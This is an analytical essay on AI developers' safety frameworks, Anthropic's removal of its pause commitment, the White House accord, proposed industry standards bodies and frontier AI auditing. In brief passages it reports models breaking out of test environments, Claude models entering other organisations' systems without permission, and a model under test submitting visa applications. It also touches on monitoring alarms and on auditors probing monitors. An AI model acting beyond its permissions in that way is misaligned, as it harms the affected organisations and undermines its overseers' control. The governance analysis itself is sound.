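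A reader could identify a larger share of the changes from OpenAI's explanation of its 2025 revision than from Anthropic's explanation, which was seven times as long. Anthropic's ran to about 14,000 words, but it was mostly argument, and Zhu counted only three separate items in it, while OpenAI's had 12.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
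| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to the 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The table leaves out xAI, which revised its framework four times without publishing any explanation, so there was nothing to compare.

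Partly announced changes make up a third of the total, and their wording can mislead. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every 12 months. Its list of changes referred to "adjusting the update cadence". Google DeepMind had defined one threshold by AI progress at, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and announced that it had sharpened its definitions. A reader of either explanation would know roughly where to look, but would probably expect the change to be stricter or at least neutral.

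OpenAI made one of the silent changes when it moved to version 2. In the earlier text, the company committed to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The new text kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention this in any of the 12 items on its list of changes. In its own list, Meta openly announced one of the largest retreats in the collection. Meta had said in its framework that it would not release a model that crossed its "high" risk threshold. The new framework allows release if safeguards reduce the risk enough.

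Meta was less open on another occasion, when it replaced the file for version 1.1 without changing the version number. The new text no longer covered models that only match the most advanced ones available, so people who downloaded version 1.1 on different days could have read different promises.

### Which way the changes went

Zhu tracked 306 material changes to existing commitments across all 12 revisions, including xAI's. In 75% of these changes, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share was 93% for Anthropic's version 3.0 and below half for both Meta's revision and Google DeepMind's latest one.

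The 75% leaves out the 173 new commitments that companies added over the same revisions. With those included, 230 of 479 changes, or 48%, loosened something, and slightly more than half tightened or added something. A new commitment may not matter as much as an old one, and a company can add many small promises while dropping a large one. The evidence supports the claim that developers usually loosen the promises they revisit, but it doesn't show that the frameworks as a whole promise less than before.

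Companies were also less clear about changes that reflected badly on them. On the strict rate, 70% of weakened commitments went unannounced or only partly announced, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. On the lenient rate, the figures were 33% and 30%, so companies seem about equally likely to leave out either kind of change completely. When they do mention a weakening, they are more likely to name the subject without saying which way the commitment changed. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write these explanations may be proudest of the new parts and describe those most carefully.

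### How far to trust the rates

In Zhu's study, a version of Claude first coded all 710 entries. Zhu reviewed and decided about a third of them individually and spot-checked the rest. Claude then coded the full set three more times, and Zhu re-read the 249 entries on which any run disagreed with him. Fresh copies of the model coded those entries again without seeing his answers. Zhu wrote the coding rules and was the only human coder.

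After the re-reading, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, because many changes first coded as silent turned out to have a vague mention somewhere. Whether a change counts as silent or partly announced evidently depends on how charitably one reads the company's wording.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed with Zhu about whether a change was silent on 94% of the relevant entries, but agreement fell to 76% when they also had to separate announced changes from partly announced ones. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with his 58%. The strict rate is therefore best read as somewhere between half and two-thirds.

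There is also a conflict of interest that better statistics can't remove, because Anthropic makes Claude and Anthropic's two revisions supply 42% of the changes in the pooled rates. The result doesn't look like favouritism, since the rate for version 3.0 is slightly above the average. But coders from one family of models may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who were trained separately. Zhu published the coding sheets and the passages, so human coders could repeat the work.

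The rate also depends on whether changes are counted by commitment or by section. If a company loosens three commitments in one section and mentions one, counting by commitment gives two silent changes, while counting by section gives none. When Zhu counted by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has calculated the same rate for another industry, so it is unclear whether AI developers are worse than banks or drug companies at describing their revisions.

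### Listing every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. Laws in California and the European Union already require developers to account for revisions, but a company can satisfy them with a general explanation of why its framework changed. Readers also need to know what changed. The list would help auditors too, because an auditor who compares a company's conduct with the current text will accept any unannounced loosening as the baseline.

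Anthropic has shown that it is practical to publish a redline, a copy with every edit marked, when revising a policy. It has done so for five revisions of its own policy, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that the redline marked all five material changes, two of which were not clear from the company's other explanations.

A redline alone would not fully meet the duty, because it marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted safeguard. In the redline Zhu traced, a reader could see two of the changes but not tell which way they went. A company would also have to decide which changes were material, and it might judge in its own favor. But anyone could check its list against the two texts, which is much easier than finding the changes unaided. The list would take little work, since the company knows what it edited. A developer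 could still weaken a promise, but it would have to do so in public, as Meta did.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause disappeared

The promise that attracted the most attention changed more than once before Anthropic dropped it. The 2023 pledge covered both scaling up and releasing models, but GovAI notes that it had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless and clearly bad actor on course to cause a catastrophe.

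Version 2.0, released in October 2024, loosened the pause commitment and widened the exception to it. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same assurance. The exception now applied if any other developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Zhu found no mention of the looser pause commitment in Anthropic's explanation of the new version.

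Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to stop training a model that had reached a certain level of ability until security for that level was ready. GovAI also quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed both statements on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave reasons in its announcement beyond the danger of falling behind careless rivals. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold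 would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened its case. Governments had meanwhile been slow to act.

Anthropic's remaining reason was that some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a report in which RAND said that security able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined its higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have gone against the purpose of the policy.

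Ambiguous tests don't require a company to give up pausing. Anthropic responded to the ambiguity by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and a pause rule could work the same way. The argument about RAND's standard is more serious, because a company that promises to pause until it meets an unattainable standard has promised to stop for good. But the promise appeared to allow for that outcome if the danger ever became that great. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic largely learned that keeping the promise might soon require a sacrifice.

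GovAI gives the best defence of the change. It argues that Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, and by its own reasoning lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that each model added little danger. Or it could drop the promise and say why. A threshold with burdensome consequences also gives a company a reason not to admit that a model has crossed it. GovAI's analysts had already thought a pause unlikely. Although they disliked the new policy at first, they concluded that honesty about the constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow.

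GovAI's analysts suggest that Anthropic could have offered other firm commitments in exchange, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Neither would have put it far behind a competitor. The analysts also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

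### Did Anthropic break its word?

Strictly speaking, Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment. There is no public evidence that it ever trained or released a model in breach of that commitment. In May 2025 it activated the safeguards for the most demanding level it had defined, and it says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels. The company also says it always planned to revise the policy.

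Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely felt it had broken a promise, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. GovAI says that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and did not correct people who believed it was.

Those critics have a point, even if rewriting a promise is not strictly breaking it. A company promises in advance to pause so that it will be bound when pausing becomes expensive. If it can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches, the promise never did what people valued it for. An employee who joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment, or a legislator who thought it made a law less urgent, is in the same position as if Anthropic had broken the commitment. Anthropic's defenders can answer that an unchangeable policy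 would be foolish when the technology moves so fast. But a company could commit to long notice before weakening a promise, which would let it adapt and give everyone else time to object.

Part of the commitment was also too vague to fully count as a promise. Anthropic had said it would pause until the required safeguards were in place, but by 2026 the next level of safeguards was ASL-4, which it had left largely undefined. The company could decide later what would satisfy the commitment, so even if it had kept the sentence, outsiders could not have told when it applied.

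Months after dropping its own commitment to pause, Anthropic suggested a worldwide pause on building the most powerful systems, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development* reported. The Future of Life Institute objects that the proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI depend on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that each can verify, and that they don't say what would start or end a pause. In the summer Anthropic, like OpenAI, paused some evaluations after its models broke out of test environments, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Amodei and other leaders then joined more than 1,100 employees of the largest developers in an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported.

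A developer can pause without having promised to, as OpenAI did in September. But when a company drops a promise to pause, outsiders can no longer predict what it will do or cite a written commitment if it doesn't pause.

### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published an open letter called the MisAnthropic Statement. The letter begins by accusing Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). At least 80 prominent people had signed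 by that day. In the organisers' newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) put the number above 1,000 six days later.

The accusation about safety pledges has the most evidence behind it, and it concerns pledges that Anthropic rewrote. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* links it to the removal of the pause commitment, which Zhu counts as one of 56 commitments that Anthropic weakened, removed or moved in the same revision. The accusation about lobbying rests on the Center for AI Safety's allegation that the company tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting oversight. If this is true, it is a reason to doubt the company's sincerity, whatever is in its safety framework.

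Anthropic never promised not to build self-improving AI, so the charge about it doesn't concern a broken promise. Mint reports that the papers for Anthropic's share sale told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The signatories object that a company that thinks something could be catastrophic shouldn't sell it as a competitive advantage. Anthropic could keep every promise in its policy without answering that objection.

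The signatories are an unusually broad group, including the economics laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and both people who want AI to slow down and people who want it to speed up. This makes it hard to dismiss the letter as the work of one faction, but it also means the signatories probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Some have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, a competitor whose record on publishing and explaining its commitments is worse than Anthropic's.

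Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed and urged investors to think twice. Four months earlier, his institute had ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, but with a grade of only C+, so the two positions are consistent. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. In September, after a researcher resigned in protest, it had said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The index supports that claim about how Anthropic compares with other developers, but the signatories are judging its safeguards against the danger that Anthropic itself describes.

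## Can the AI industry police itself?

A company can believe its product is dangerous, employ people who care about the danger, and still choose less safety than the public wants. Suppose a developer could spend $40 million on a precaution, such as a longer round of testing, that cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. On average, the precaution saves society $100 million. But suppose the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, because some victims can't prove what caused their losses, others never sue, and a bankrupt company pays nobody in full. Then the precaution saves the developer only $10 million on average, $30 million less than it costs.

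Economists call the other nine-tenths an external cost. A company that looks only at its own accounts will buy a precaution if

share of the harm it pays × cut in probability × size of the harm > cost of the precaution

In this example, the precaution would be financially worthwhile for the developer only if it expected to pay more than 40% of the harm. Good intentions can make up the difference if they are strong enough. Outsiders would gain $90 million from the precaution, so to cover the $30 million shortfall, the company's leaders would have to value each dollar of strangers' losses at 33 cents of the company's own money and justify that to their shareholders.

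Competition makes precautions more expensive for developers. Suppose extra testing costs $40 million and prevents $100 million in expected harm, but it delays the release by a month, and customers worth $60 million in profit go to a rival. The testing now costs the developer $100 million. Society still gains from it, because the $60 million went to the rival and was not lost. But even a developer that expected to pay for all the harm would only break even by testing.

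Customers could encourage safety by paying more for a safer model, if they could recognise one. A business can easily compare two models' prices and abilities, but it can't see how well either developer contained its model during training. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a similar problem with used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for a good one, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Many people whom a misused AI model could hurt are also not its customers, so even well-informed buyers might not pay to protect them.

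An agreement among developers solves only part of the problem. If every rival takes the same precaution, nobody loses customers over it and its cost falls back to $40 million, but each developer still expects to save only $10 million. So an agreement can stop a race but still leave its members less careful than the public would like, unless they also have to pay more of the cost of a disaster or face penalties for breaking the agreement.

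### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two American industries tried to police themselves after disasters that frightened the public. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, part-owned by the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's trade body, responded in the late 1980s with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

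In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. They compared plants of similar size in the same line of business from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government, weighted by each chemical's toxicity. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox pointed to the lack of sanctions. In those years the industry's trade association required no outside check that members followed the program's codes, and it had not expelled anyone for ignoring them.

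Later work by the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger partly supports that finding. In 2013 they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study they found that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds. One explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the damage from pollution falls on the neighbours. If that is right, the programme worked where members bore a large share of the harm themselves. These results don't show how the programme performed after the association began to require outside certification in the 2000s.

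The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within a year of the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs an American power reactor belongs to it. INPO sends teams, including engineers on loan from other plants, to inspect each site about every two years. It grades the plants and privately tells the chief executives one another's grades. The industry's insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

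Reactors became more reliable. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care, because every operator joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC's tighter rules after Three Mile Island and operators' growing experience may also explain some of the improvement. However, neither INPO nor the NRC caught the corrosion that had eaten a hole in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers found it in 2002.

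Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), shows more clearly how the two bodies worked together. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its managers had done little in response. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leadership a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO had known about the problem early, but its criticism brought about the change it wanted only after the NRC had used its power.

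| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Members reported on themselves | Inspectors, including engineers from other companies |
| What a poor performer risked | Little; the association expelled nobody | Embarrassment before its peers, dearer insurance and trouble with the NRC |
| Public regulator | Enforced pollution laws, but not the programme's codes | Could close a plant |
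| Cost of another member's failure | Damage to the industry's name | Damage to the industry's name, a share of the compensation and possibly closure |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak; most were local monopolies |

The shared compensation comes from a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, so each company has a reason to care how the others behave.

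Like the nuclear reactor operators, AI developers are few and fear that one company's disaster could bring restrictions on all of them. But they compete much harder than the electricity monopolies did. They don't share liability, and no regulator in the United States can close them for unsafe work as the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump had lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives, and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign.

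The accord describes four "layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. Recent incidents prompted its wording about models that break into computer systems. Besides OpenAI's breakout that summer, Infosecurity Magazine lists a testing incident at Meta and four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

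The accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Layer | What each company should do | Dates agreed in December | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them out of systems they shouldn't enter | Publish a roadmap by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How much risk is too much |
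| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December | Whether the team can stop a release |
| Outside auditor | Assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" | Hire one by 31 December | Who it is, when it must finish and what it will publish |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that someone fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What it must do after a bad report |

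The task force has done a little more since the accord. Gold reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) that it adopted a charter in October. Its first formal "action" followed an incident in which a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, as Gold reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). By early December the companies had agreed to a timetable, but none of its deadlines had arrived.

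#### What supporters say

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would police one another. He argued that "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). His argument depends on how much of the harm a developer would bear, and for moderate disasters he may be right. An accident that did $10 billion in damage could cost a famous company more than that in lost customers and new restrictions. The argument is weaker for the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $1 trillion would bear at most a tenth of the cost of a $10 trillion disaster.

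To police each other, rivals also need a way to see inside one another's companies, which the accord doesn't provide. Musk had suggested a way two weeks earlier, when he called for the big American developers and three or four Chinese ones to let competitors test their models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord's backing for outside auditors marked a change in Washington. Eastland explains in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials had distrusted the groups best placed to assess models. Many of those groups have ties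 to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often want to slow AI down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", was at the lunch. Trump, who once called fears of AI doom a hoax, has now agreed in writing that developers need independent checks, which will make it harder for a developer to argue that such checks are unreasonable.

There is also a legal argument for written pledges. In 2023, Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that publicly promises to test its models and doesn't might therefore be breaking the law, even though no law required the promise. The argument applies to the accord too, but the FTC would have to show that a statement was misleading, which is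 hard when the statement is vague.

#### What critics say

Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* objects to the vagueness of the accord's key sentence, which says the companies "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. The author used to negotiate agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can impose conditions on foreign takeovers. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The author argues that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The author finds the word "will" only in the companies' undertaking to meet regularly and set standards.

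This reading is slightly too harsh, because the signatories also say near the end that each company is "committed to doing this". The December dates are firmer still, since anyone could find out in January whether a company had hired an auditor. The quality of the work remains unverifiable. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, noted that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained that it lets companies define safety for themselves and sets no consequences for a breach. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* includes both criticisms, along with that of the psychologist Gary Marcus, who thought the accord amounted to an agreement not to be regulated. Wheeler (2026) similarly objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*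 that the companies remain free to decide how much oversight they get.

An auditor who assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" takes the company's intentions as the standard. If a developer intends its filters to stop half of all dangerous requests and they do, the controls are working as intended. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so six companies could hire six auditors who do six different things. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the results. The accord gives an outsider some information and lets it judge largely by the company's own standard, but a bad verdict has no consequence beyond what the company's own board decides.

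Before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that, to have an effect, outside testing needs standards of measurement, a duty to fix what testers find, and a way of telling outsiders about failures, among other things. Without them, she said, evaluations risk becoming a "checkbox exercise". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though her company sells AI assurance and could gain from an answer that requires accredited firms.

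*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including the European Union's AI Act and the US rules for medical devices, and judges developers' voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design of the six. Rost rated accountability for medical devices as strong because the regulator reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and can order a recall afterwards. He made all the ratings himself and says another analyst might differ on close calls, but a body that can order a recall clearly provides stronger accountability than one that can't.

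Supporters can fairly answer that Congress had passed nothing stronger, so the choice in September was between the accord and no agreement. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the companies had no consensus on standards and that Congress knew less about the technology than they did. This is a good reason for lawmakers not to write the tests themselves, but they could still require companies to take tests that experts write.

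### The Paris Call

In November 2026 the governments of Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings of danger and shut systems down when things go wrong.

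This goes further than the accord on shutdowns. But BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, and the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not join. Mistral signed, but it has not kept its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework.

Another set of promises followed on 4 December, when King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI with executives from several developers. Under one principle, developers and the businesses that use their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harms "proportionately". The principles don't define that word, though courts could one day do so. The principles are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

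### A FINRA for AI

The most developed proposal for industry self-regulation came from Demis Hassabis, the Google DeepMind co-founder who ran the company until August 2026 and now chairs it. In July he called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices US brokerage firms. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted the body to be able to slow the industry down if necessary.

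ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* describes how his proposed testing body would work. A model would count as "frontier" if it did well enough on a set of benchmarks, which would spare start-ups and universities. Its developer would give the model to the body 30 days before release. The body would test for biological, security and other dangers and for ways around the safeguards, with help from federal agencies and national laboratories. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also wanted government oversight, funding mostly from the industry, and a staff of independent experts that included representatives of open-source developers.

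In September, a plan emerged for an AI standards body that left out the government. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Nobody had said what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

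Some in the industry dislike both versions. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a FINRA-style body in a phone call that summer, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them. His worry is reasonable, because three large companies could write rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller rivals can't.

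#### Where FINRA's power comes from

FINRA is private and funded by its members. But its most important powers depend on the Securities Exchange Act, the federal law on trading shares, and on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA.

| Power | What FINRA's rests on | What a voluntary AI body would have |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law bars nearly all firms that trade securities for the public from doing so unless they join | Companies could stay out or leave |
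| Rules | The law requires FINRA to have them, and the SEC must approve most | Rules would bind members only, with no public approval |
| Records and testimony | Members must hand them over under its rules or face expulsion | A contract, for as long as the company remained a member |
| Fines | Its rules, backed by the threat of expulsion | A contract |
| Expulsion | Ends most of a firm's business, because the law requires membership | An expelled developer could go on releasing models |
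| Appeals | To the SEC and then the federal courts | Whatever the members agreed |

Compulsory membership supports most of the others. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that FINRA couldn't go to court to collect its fines. Firms usually pay anyway, because a firm that FINRA expels can't stay in the business. An AI developer that left the Standards Authority would lose some reputation and perhaps some customers, but it could keep selling its models.

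The government's supervision protects FINRA as well as restraining it. Competitors that agree to keep a rival's product off the market risk breaking antitrust law, but courts have held that antitrust law can give way where the SEC supervises the industry's conduct. A private AI authority that told a developer to hold back a model would have no such protection, so Gomez's word "cartel" could become a legal argument. The supervision also has to be substantive. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision, reasoning that a private body probably can't hold that much power alone.

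Legal powers don't guarantee good policing. FINRA and its predecessor regulated Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without exposing his fraud, though the SEC missed it too. FINRA shows how a private body can get authority but is weaker evidence that such a body will use it well.

Several people have suggested restoring the government's role in the plan. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly considering an AI regulator that would answer to the SEC. The same month, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised G7 leaders to accept the companies' offer to help set standards, as long as governments and civil society also took part and the results were enforceable. Either change would partly address Gomez's complaint by giving smaller companies someone to appeal to other than their largest rivals.

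Such a law would affect foreign developers only if they wanted to sell in the United States. ITPro observes that Hassabis offered them no other reason to submit to an American body, and China has called for a global organisation instead. A ban on selling would also have little effect on a developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download.

INPO, a private body, did useful work without a law like FINRA's because the NRC regulated the same plants. The Standards Authority could do some of the same work now. Developers lose little to their rivals by sharing accident reports and agreeing on qualified auditors, and they learn from each other's mistakes. The authority would have the least power over a member whose most valuable model had just failed its tests, because that company could resign and release the model anyway unless a government stepped in.

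## Can outside auditors check what companies do in private?

The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, but the accord barely describes what those auditors will do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in January, had already described in more detail how an audit of a frontier developer should work, from the claim being checked to the published opinion. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess developers, so they know the work at first hand and could gain if it expands.

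### From claim to opinion

In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule for alarms about its models. Staff were to pause a suspicious activity if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI responded slowly to an alarm that September, which gives outside auditors a reason to check whether the company follows the rule.

An auditor needs a claim specific enough to be proved false. "We respond quickly to alarms" is too vague to check. "Staff pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they have ruled out a false alarm" is much better, though the auditor would still have to find out which alarms it covers. Outsiders can't tell whether the claim covered the September alarm.

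Brundage and colleagues would then have the auditor judge the company against its own safety policies, the regulations that apply to it and the best practice in its industry. A company that stops every suspicious job in 29 minutes passes under its own policy, but an auditor who also looked at best practice might report that another developer's system stops such jobs automatically, within seconds. This is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and not merely confirm the ones the company selected.

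They also want auditors to look at risks the company has made no claims about. Their list covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm inside a company even if the company never releases it.

For the alarm rule, the auditor would need the log of alarms, the records of when each job stopped, and interviews with the people on duty. Checking every entry might take too long, so the auditor could draw a random sample. If all *n* alarms in the sample turn out to have been handled on time, the highest rate of late responses *p* that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, solves

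(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

With a sample of 1,000 alarms, *p* is about 0.3%, so if the company had 100,000 alarms that year, about 300 late responses could have gone unnoticed. The calculation works only if the auditor draws the sample, because the auditor can learn little about the rest from records the company picked. The log also omits incidents that set off no alarm. To find those, the auditor has to attack the monitoring system and see what gets past it.

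Because companies will worry about their secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI could summarise the material for the auditors. But an auditor who reads only the summary has to trust the AI that wrote it, and perhaps the company that supplied the AI.

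How much an audit proves depends on how much the auditor had to take on trust. The paper grades this in four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What the auditor can vouch for | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
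| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All this, and that the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

An auditor who reads an alarm log that the company exported is near the bottom of this scale, and one who extracts the log directly from the company's systems is higher. Nobody can yet rule out that a determined company altered the records before the auditor arrived.

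The audit ends in a published opinion that sets out its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and any recommendations. The company may correct factual errors but may not influence the conclusions. The public might get a redacted version, while the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator get the full one. The opinion would list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. OpenAI rebuilt its procedure for stopping models within three months of adopting the August rule, so an opinion on that rule would soon have lapsed.

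### What a short test of a finished model misses

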